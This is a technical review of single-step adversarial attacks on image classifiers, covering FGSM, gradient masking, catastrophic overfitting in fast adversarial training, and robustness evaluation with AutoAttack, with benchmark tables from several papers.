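Other designs contain a step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. FGSM again leaves the image unchanged, although a change of 8 levels might push many pixels across a rounding threshold. Athalye and colleagues run the real defence in the forward pass and replace the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The simplest approximation treats the rounded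 image as the original. This makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, and FGSM takes only one.

A step like this can also provide real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and only 6 percent have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes a perturbation of up to 0.3 on all but about 6 percent of the pixels. An ordinary network with this rounding step had an error rate of at most 11.4 percent under their white-box I-FGSM attack, similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Colour photographs have many more intermediate values, so rounding protects them much less.

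Some defences resize the image randomly or add noise inside the network, which makes a single gradient unreliable because it changes on every run. Suppose that each pixel's average gradient entry is a tenth as large as its standard deviation across runs. If the noise is normally distributed, one run gives the right sign for about 54 percent of the pixels. If the average entries are also equal in size, FGSM achieves only 8 percent of the linearised gain it would achieve with every sign right. Averaging the gradient over 100 runs raises the share of correct signs to 84 percent and the gain to 68 percent.

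Athalye and colleagues use this kind of averaging, which they call expectation over transformation, to attack randomised defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that most of the apparent robustness of defences based on injected noise often comes from obfuscated gradients. R+FGSM doesn't help against such a defence, because the gradient is just as noisy after the random step as before it.

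## What training on single-step attacks shows

Single-step attacks can be strong enough to train a robust model even when they are too weak to test one. On a standard benchmark, the best single-step training methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training with about half the computation or less. But single-step training can also produce a model with no robustness, and detecting this failure requires a stronger attack.

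### When one step is enough for training

When no gradient entry changes sign within the perturbation budget, FGSM is optimal, so training on FGSM images lowers the same worst-case loss that PGD training is meant to lower. FGSM training should therefore work as long as the loss stays roughly linear around the training images.

The training objective does nothing to keep the loss linear around each input, so a model can settle into the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, where FGSM produces harmless points. PGD training is less vulnerable to this because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step and can correct for a misleading first one.

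### Catastrophic overfitting

Many single-step training runs go well at first, then fail abruptly. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one epoch (a pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In per-epoch measurements, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 percent to 0.5 percent in a single epoch. Checkpoints 25 batches apart showed that the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

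Over one stretch of 100 training batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction used in training and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the FGSM step was no longer aligned with the perturbations that fooled the model.

That similarity had begun to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in its own FGSM run. The gradients at the start and end of the training step began to disagree at around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD about 50 batches later. The loss therefore stops being linear before the model loses its robustness.

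The model also loses robustness on some images before others. In Pan's run, 16 percent of the images that had resisted PGD became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The images that failed early tended to be those the model had classified by a narrow margin while it was still robust.

A weak multi-step attack can miss this failure entirely. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2 levels each rose to 86 percent while a ten-step attack defeated the model. A developer training with FGSM can check for the failure adequately by running ten PGD steps on 1,000 validation images. This takes 10,000 gradients per epoch, compared with about 98,000 for FGSM training on 49,000 images.

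### Random starts, gradient alignment and stronger noise

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work by starting the attack from a random point. Their method, FGSM-RS, draws each entry of $u$ uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and trains on

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(u + 1.25\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+u,\,y))\big),$$

where clipping enforces the budget. The long step makes up for most of what the random start costs. If the loss is linear, 62.5 percent of the pixel values end at the edge of the budget, and the average gain is 86 percent of FGSM's. According to Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, FGSM-RS can produce models more than 7 percentage points more robust than plain FGSM training does.

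Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the random start stops working at larger budgets. Results from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, illustrate the problem. They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and tested both the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD and the final one:

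| Dataset and checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| CIFAR-10, final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 30.40% | 14.78% | 11.74% | 6.12% |
| CIFAR-100, final | 39.40% | 47.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The final CIFAR-100 model is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. The same was true of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network when it showed label leaking.

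Andriushchenko and Flammarion's answer was GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes direction near the image:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+u,y)\big), \qquad u_i \text{ uniform between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

FGSM training needs the gradient to keep its signs, and the penalty encourages this by encouraging the gradient to keep its direction. Zhao and Bagchi report a gain of more than 10 percentage points in robustness over plain FGSM training. But the penalty checks the gradient only at random points, while FGSM moves to a corner of the box, so the penalty could miss a distortion that occurs only in the direction of the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs. Penalising a gradient also requires differentiating through it, which makes training much slower.

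N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022) by de Jorge and colleagues, uses more noise and no extra penalty:

$$\delta = u + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+u,\,y)), \qquad u_i \text{ uniform between } -k \text{ and } k, \quad k > \epsilon.$$

It does not clip the result to the budget. With $k = 2\epsilon$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$, for example, a pixel value can move by as much as $3\epsilon$. The training images therefore cover a larger region than the test attack is allowed to use, and clipping never cancels part of the gradient step.

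### How the methods compare with PGD training

Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods in *FastAT Benchmark* and ran them with the same network, data and schedule. The table gives averages over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column compares each method's training time with that of PGD training.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Relative time |
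|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 28% |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 27% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 28% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 80% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 37% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 42% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 100% |

LIET removes label information during training. NuAT penalises differences between the model's scores on clean and attacked images, measured across a whole batch. Plain FGSM looks better here than in the runs described above because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. If a run collapsed at epoch 20, for example, they could still use a fairly robust model from epoch 19.

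Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 that depends on the baseline. Several single-step methods trained with weight averaging easily beat PGD training without it, which reached 44.33 percent under AutoAttack. None beat PGD training with averaging under AutoAttack. The ranking also depends on the test attack, since LIET scored higher than PGD training with averaging under 50 steps of PGD.

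The results on harder datasets are similarly close. On CIFAR-100, LIET reached 26.64 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and averaged PGD training reached 26.90 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10, LIET reached 19.88 percent and averaged PGD training 19.77 percent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, and LIET took 40 percent of the training time. GradAlign reached only 17.87 percent on Tiny-ImageNet and took 26 percent longer than PGD training, so it lost its only advantage, which was speed.

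An average can also hide a run in which robustness collapsed. FGSM-RS had a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47 percent and one at about 3 percent would give those figures. A developer who trains only one model needs to know how often a method fails, and three runs per method give only a rough estimate.

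### What might cause the collapse

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the collapse, each with a remedy that works in at least some settings. A remedy's success is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because quite different changes to training prevent the collapse. The order in which the symptoms appear is more informative, and the loss seems to bend early, before the other symptoms appear.

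One proposed cause is the abnormal adversarial example, a training perturbation that lowers the loss instead of raising it. FGSM produced one in the one-pixel example of the degenerate minimum. Lin, Yu and Liu introduced AAER, a penalty on such examples, in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2023). Teymourian and colleagues report that abnormal examples become more frequent when a model collapses, but in the run they tracked, the increase came after gradient alignment had begun to fall. Abnormal examples therefore look more like a result of the curved loss than its cause, though training on them may increase the curvature.

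Teymourian and colleagues attribute this collapse to the fixed size of the training step. They measured a collapsed model's accuracy under FGSM with different step sizes. Accuracy was high with a step of 6 levels but much lower with a step of 2. The model had learned to classify images at the distance where training usually placed them, but remained vulnerable closer to the clean image. This is direct evidence that the loss curves along the training direction itself, which a method that compares gradients at random points might not detect.

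Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed model to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In their account, the FGSM perturbations for each class share a faint pattern, and the model learns to recognise the class from it. Kurakin and colleagues explained label leaking in much the same way.

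To test the idea, they kept a running average of the sign perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that favours perturbations far from that average. With this term, FGSM-RS at 16/255 had a final accuracy of 33.99 percent under ten-step PGD and 14.76 percent under AutoAttack, compared with zero under both without it. They take this to confirm that the class patterns exist. But the term as printed depends only on the signs, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so it is unclear from the formula how the term changes the weights.

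Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with a trigger for each class. In a healthy model, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. After the collapse the groups overlapped completely, even though triggers that identify classes have to differ between them. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is weak and is only a small part of the perturbation. A more direct test would be to add one class's average pattern to images of other classes and check whether the model then predicts that class.

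Their evidence about the weights is stronger. Collapsed models had some weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three FGSM-RS runs at 16/255, and the final models scored 15.70 percent under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent it. One epoch of training on clean images also returned collapsed models to a stable state, but they tended to collapse again.

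Pan asks why training does not undo the damage. During training, Pan kept a moving average $\bar w$ of the weights alongside the current weights $w$, and then measured the model at points between the two:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Along these paths, the loss on FGSM images stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level, even though Pan recomputed the attack at every point. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77 percent of its starting value. The training loss has no barrier between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so gradient descent on that loss does little to make collapsed weights robust again.

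This accounts better for why a collapse lasts than for why one starts. Pan suggests that the weights drift at random in directions that barely affect the training loss, and that averaging cancels the drift. But averaging doesn't cancel a random walk, because the variance of the running average keeps growing too, at about a third of the rate for the walk itself. Pan's moving average also responds slowly. With a decay of 0.9995 per batch, the latest 100 batches make up only 5 percent of it, so the averaged model would remain robust through a sudden collapse whatever the cause. Delay can't fully explain that robustness, however, because the averaged model never collapsed in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark.

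The proposed remedy resets the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined it with a single-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked scores. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them. With resets, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45 percent, almost equal to that of averaged PGD training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training.

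Only one of the four runs needed a reset, so there is little direct evidence that resets help. In that run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the model finished at 7.94 percent instead of 50.61 percent. Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drifted too. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method beat averaged PGD training by 0.25 and 0.70 points without any resets, so those gains came from the penalties on the scores.

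### Choosing the step size from the curvature

If problems begin when the loss deviates too far from its linear approximation, one possible remedy is to shorten the attack step during training. Teymourian and colleagues propose SORA, a method that uses gradients already computed in training to estimate how long the step should be.

The best length for a sign step is $t^* = \|g\|_1/c$, where $c$ measures how strongly the loss bends downward in that direction. Let $g'$ be the gradient after a step of length $t$. In the second-order approximation, $\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g' = \|g\|_1 - tc$, and therefore

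$$t^* = \frac{t}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio $r$ equals 1 if the loss is linear and falls as the loss bends downward more sharply. In the earlier example with $\|g\|_1 = 20$ and $c = 400$, a step of 8 levels gives $r \approx 0.37$, and the formula returns 0.05, or about 13 levels.

SORA has to calculate $t^*$ before the attack takes its step, when $g'$ is not yet available. It therefore uses a moving average of $r$ from earlier batches, replaces $t$ with a constant of 0.02, and caps the result at $2\epsilon$. It starts each image at a random point and moves each pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a random amount between zero and the calculated length. SORA never computes a Hessian, and each update takes two forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD training.

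At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies whenever the averaged ratio exceeds about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum length for all but a few early batches, so its curvature estimate made almost no difference there. It mattered on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. These are results for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
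|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM and AAER both avoid collapse on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark but leave almost no robustness on PathMNIST, so success on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to success on another. The PathMNIST comparison somewhat favours SORA, because each rival used the single best configuration from earlier work instead of settings tuned for that dataset. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings and report that any that worked on PathMNIST caused a large drop on other datasets. This is a serious drawback in a general-purpose method, but it matters less to a developer who cares about only one dataset.

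In a test on PathMNIST, nearly all of SORA's benefit came from adapting the step length to the curvature. The full method scored 45.56 percent under ten-step PGD, but only 17.23 percent without this adaptation. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered the score only to 45.35 percent, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of varied perturbations.

### Changing the loss instead of the attack

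A developer can also keep the single-step attack and change what the model learns from it. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound. If $z$ and $z'$ are the model's scores for the clean and attacked images, the bound is

$$L(z') \;\le\; L(z) + \nabla_z L(z)\cdot(z'-z) + \tfrac14\,\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

The bound holds because the curvature of cross-entropy, as a function of the scores, never exceeds ½. Suppose a two-class model scores the true class 2 higher than the other class, and the attack lowers the true class's score by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The attacked loss is 0.69, while the bound is $0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87$. The last term is large whenever the scores change a lot, even if the perturbation lowers the loss.

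You and Lee added the bound to existing methods and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD row used ten attack steps.

| Training method | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, upper bound | Hours, usual loss | Hours, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

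N-FGSM with the bound comes within 1.4 points of ordinary PGD training and takes 30 percent as long. But PGD training gains about as much from the bound, so the new loss improves training in general without closing the gap between one-step and ten-step training.

The bound also made FGSM-RS worse, and its clean accuracy fell from 84.32 to 71.13 percent. You and Lee attribute this to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS generates. The formula is consistent with that explanation, since it bounds the loss only for the perturbation that the attack found. If FGSM picks a harmless point, the bound can be low even though the loss is high elsewhere in the box.

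### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

Single-step training is more stable when it starts from a robust model. Zhao and Bagchi took a Swin transformer that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets with plain FGSM, without a random start or any extra penalty. On Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs, stability depended on how much of the network they allowed to change:

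| Weights that fine-tuning changes | Largest stable budget |
|---|---|
| All weights | 8 levels |
| Small added layers and the final layer | 12 levels |
| Biases and the final layer | 16 levels |
| Final layer only | 32 levels |

Zhao and Bagchi also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8 levels, and it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. They suggest that freezing most of the network limits how far training can distort its features and so keeps it away from the degenerate minimum. The pattern in the table fits that idea. The contrast with training from scratch is weaker evidence, because it also compares a transformer with a convolutional network.

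Averaged over five datasets and these four kinds of fine-tuning, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 1.39 points lower after FGSM fine-tuning than after seven-step PGD fine-tuning at 8 levels, and 0.39 points lower at 4 levels. FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter of the time, as expected from two passes per update instead of eight. The gap was also small under AutoAttack, run on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. At 8 levels, accuracy on photographs of dogs averaged 25.9 percent with FGSM fine-tuning and 26.4 percent with PGD fine-tuning. On photographs of flowers, the averages were 41.1 and 41.5 percent.

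On Caltech256 at 8 levels, the remedies for catastrophic overfitting brought no benefit. Plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD, and FGSM with a random start averaged 53.28 percent. GradAlign also took 51 percent longer than plain FGSM.

Single-step training can avoid collapse and still produce less robustness than multi-step training at some perturbation budgets. At a budget of 32 levels, fine-tuning only the final layer with FGSM remained stable but produced about half the robustness of PGD fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi found that as the budget grew, the two attacks' perturbations became less alike and FGSM became the weaker attack. The fourfold saving also applies only to the fine-tuning, not to the adversarial training that made the starting model robust.

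## What a single-step attack can show in a robustness evaluation

If a single FGSM step within the budget changes a model's prediction on an image, the model is vulnerable on that image. A failed step generally doesn't show that the model is robust there, because another perturbation within the same budget may succeed. For models where FGSM is exactly optimal, such as two-class logistic regression, a failed step does show that the image is safe within that budget.

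### Counting the images that survive every attack

Let $s_{a,i}$ equal 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. An image that no allowed perturbation can fool survives every attack, so the robust accuracy $R$ on $N$ images satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i \min_a s_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac1N\sum_i s_{a,i}.$$

The expression on the right is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack. The middle one counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried, which gives a tighter upper bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this image-by-image count.

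Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an evaluator then runs three attacks on those 900:

| Attack | Images it fools | Images no earlier attack fooled | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| PGD | 520 | 130 | 370 |
| Square Attack | 300 | 20 | 350 |

FGSM alone gives an upper bound of 50 percent on robust accuracy, PGD alone gives 38 percent, and all three attacks together give 35 percent. FGSM fools the model on 10 images where PGD fails, so adding it to PGD lowers the bound even though it is the weaker attack. The 35 percent bound holds exactly for these 1,000 images. As an estimate for new images, it has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which further attacks can't reduce.

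The 100 images that the model misclassifies without any attack still count as failures. This rule keeps accuracy under FGSM from exceeding clean accuracy, which label leaking can otherwise cause.

How likely an image that survives FGSM is to survive a stronger attack depends on the model. On Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network, up to 82 percent of the images that survived FGSM could also have survived the strongest PGD attack. The figure is at most 11 percent for their normally trained wide network and zero for the network that Wang and Zhang trained on FGSM images. An evaluator can't tell from the FGSM score alone which case applies.

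### Where FGSM is useful

FGSM is a good first test of the evaluation code. A single step at 8/255 badly damages most undefended image classifiers, so if accuracy hardly falls on one, the code probably contains an error. For example, the evaluator may have applied a budget of 8/255 to pixels stored on a scale from 0 to 255, which changes each pixel value by only about 0.03. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar undefended model for the same reason. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works.

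FGSM can also remove easy images before a slower attack, though this saves little work. AutoAttack runs 1,900 iterations of gradient-based attacks and then 5,000 queries of a random search on each image that it never fools. Suppose that FGSM fools 3,000 of 10,000 images and that no attack fools 4,400 of them. Removing the 3,000 early saves at most 100 iterations each, or 300,000 in total, while the 4,400 need about 8.4 million. The FGSM pass therefore cuts the work by less than 4 percent, because most of the work is spent on images that no attack can fool.

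During single-step training, FGSM accuracy takes almost no extra computation to record, but it is informative only alongside accuracy under PGD. On its own, it can make catastrophic overfitting look like an improvement.

The same comparison can reveal gradient masking in a trained model. Warning signs include higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean inputs, a large drop in accuracy when a random step is added before the sign step (as in R+FGSM), and FGSM examples made on another network that reduce accuracy more than those made on the model itself.

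### When one step beats many

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that iterated attacks outperform single-step ones, because the opposite result often means that the iterated attack is incorrect. With suitable steps, an iterated attack can reach the point FGSM reaches, as well as many others. But a particular run may not reach that point, so the check can fail for several reasons.

The simplest flaw in an iterative attack is a step size that is too small. Ten steps of half a level can move a pixel by at most 5 levels, even if the budget is 8. On a linear loss, such an attack raises the loss five eighths as much as FGSM does. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the maximum. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. If the loss does not move fairly steadily in the attacker's direction, smaller steps may help.

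A coding error can produce the same symptom, and so can an unfair comparison, such as comparing a targeted single-step attack with an untargeted iterated one. The check also applies only to white-box attacks, because in a transfer attack FGSM often beats plain I-FGSM even when the code is correct.

If a single step still beats a tuned iterated attack, masked gradients become a more likely explanation. Small steps can get stuck at a small local maximum of the loss near the clean image, while one large step passes over it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw a related pattern when they ran PGD with three step sizes on dozens of defended models. A step of $2\epsilon$ did worse than smaller steps on most models but did best on several whose defences seemed to make the loss hard to maximize.

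A step of $2\epsilon$ spans the full width of the box, so after clipping, every pixel with a non-zero gradient sits at one edge of its range. The attack jumps from corner to corner, and Croce and Hein compare it to an informed random search. When it beats an attack that increases the loss in small steps, the gradients probably give little useful information about how to increase the loss.

FGSM sometimes succeeds on an image where a well-tuned PGD run fails, because the two attacks end at different points. This is not a sign of a fault, and the image-by-image count already includes these successes.

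### Other tests for masked gradients

An attacker who has the gradients can ignore them, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as one that uses only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues treat a white-box attack doing worse as strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend trying at least one attack that uses the model's class probabilities and another that uses only its final label. The label-only attack needs many more queries, but a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident.

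They also recommend a transfer attack from a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, for instance, that network is a good surrogate because the attacker can compute its gradients without going through the added layers. The transfer attack should succeed less often than a white-box attack on the defended model.

Purely random search is a cruder check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If any of these succeed where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved. A failed random search is much less informative. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

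Another test is to raise the budget. The best attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack failed, not that the model is robust. But FGSM can fail this test on any model, because it moves pixels as far as possible and usually takes them past grey. With FGSM, a small rise in accuracy as the budget grows may reflect only curvature along the one line it follows.

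Some defences make the gradient vanish, which an evaluator can check by counting its zero entries. Croce and Hein did this for a CIFAR-10 network on which 100 steps of PGD had little effect, and found that almost every entry was zero. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant, which does not change its predictions, made the attack much more effective. The network's accuracy was 79.67 percent under their improved PGD attack on cross-entropy and 40.22 percent under all of their attacks together.

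Passing every check doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Carlini and colleagues describe their whole checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They think some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest at the time, failed at least one.

### How weak attacks misled evaluators

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their inventors' own tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 study broke six of nine defences completely and one partially. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues introduced SPSA, an attack that needs no usable gradient because it estimates one from the model's outputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, SPSA has broken many defences.

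*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes separate attacks on thirteen defences. The attacks are called adaptive because each is fitted to its defence. The attackers first read each defence's paper for reasons why it might still be vulnerable. In most cases they then designed a loss on which gradient steps could succeed, chose a way to optimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. The aim was to judge the original evaluations, and the paper leaves open whether some of the underlying ideas might improve robustness.

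Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, on 49 models without adjusting it to any of them. For all but one model, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, accuracy was only 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original evaluation had used an attack that required much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

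Two of the 49 models were defended networks from Wang and Zhang, whose results exposed the weakness of the single-step networks in the earlier section. Their paper reported accuracies of 58.6 and 66.9 percent for the two models, but AutoAttack reduced these to 29.35 and 26.93 percent. The paper's weaker tests had overestimated both networks' robustness and ranked them in the wrong order.

Most of these failures do not come from FGSM alone. Croce and Hein say that most papers relied on PGD or on weaker versions of it, such as FGSM. The failures are therefore mainly evidence that a fixed attack can give misleading results, even with many steps. A single-step attack has even fewer chances to correct for a misleading gradient.

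The 2019 guidelines say that nobody should use FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. They state that it was "never intended to be a strong attack", and Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, is one of their nine authors. The guidelines also warn against testing a model only with the attack used in its training, however strong, because the model may have adapted to it.

Running many similar attacks is not enough to evaluate robustness. I-FGSM and PGD differ mainly in their starting points, so pairing one of them with a different kind of attack is more useful than running both. Carlini and colleagues suggest using at least ten random starts, and they advise doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although attacks in one study needed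 a million.

### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the result does not depend on how well each evaluator tunes them. Two of the four, both versions of APGD, use the sign of the gradient directly. Under an l-infinity limit, APGD takes sign steps and adds some momentum from the previous move.

APGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the box with large steps before it climbs towards a nearby maximum with smaller ones.

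The first of these steps can differ from FGSM only in its starting point. From anywhere in the box, a sign step of $2\epsilon$ is large enough to move each pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge, so after clipping, APGD is at the corner given by the gradient signs. If the attack starts at the clean image, that corner is the FGSM point. APGD keeps the highest-loss point it has found, so from that start its final loss can't be lower than FGSM's.

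The two versions differ in the loss. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the class scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives the same loss, $-200/400 = -0.5$. Inflating the scores alone therefore can't weaken this loss, though it can weaken cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss, targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

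The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, rather than maximizing the loss within a budget. An image counts as vulnerable if that perturbation fits within the budget. AutoAttack's version targets one wrong class at a time and replaces the boundary between that class and the true one with a linear approximation. If the valid pixel range doesn't interfere, the distance to that approximate boundary follows from the formula for a two-class linear classifier.

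To reach the decision boundary with the smallest l-infinity change, an attack moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. The sign of the gradient gives the direction, as in FGSM, but the distance to the boundary sets the step length. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack uses gradients of the scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, which helps when the model is so confident that the loss gradient vanishes.

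The last attack is Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients at all. These are the accuracies Croce and Hein found for five CIFAR-10 models under each attack separately and under all four together, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
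| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Modified softmax loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

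On the PGD-trained network, all three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. On each of the other four networks, at least one attack overestimates accuracy by more than 40 points. Cross-entropy fails badly on the modified softmax loss, and FAB fools no additional images on the k-winners-take-all network. That network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes, and the random search beats every attack that uses gradients. A longer random search lowered the network's accuracy to 8.0 percent on 500 images.

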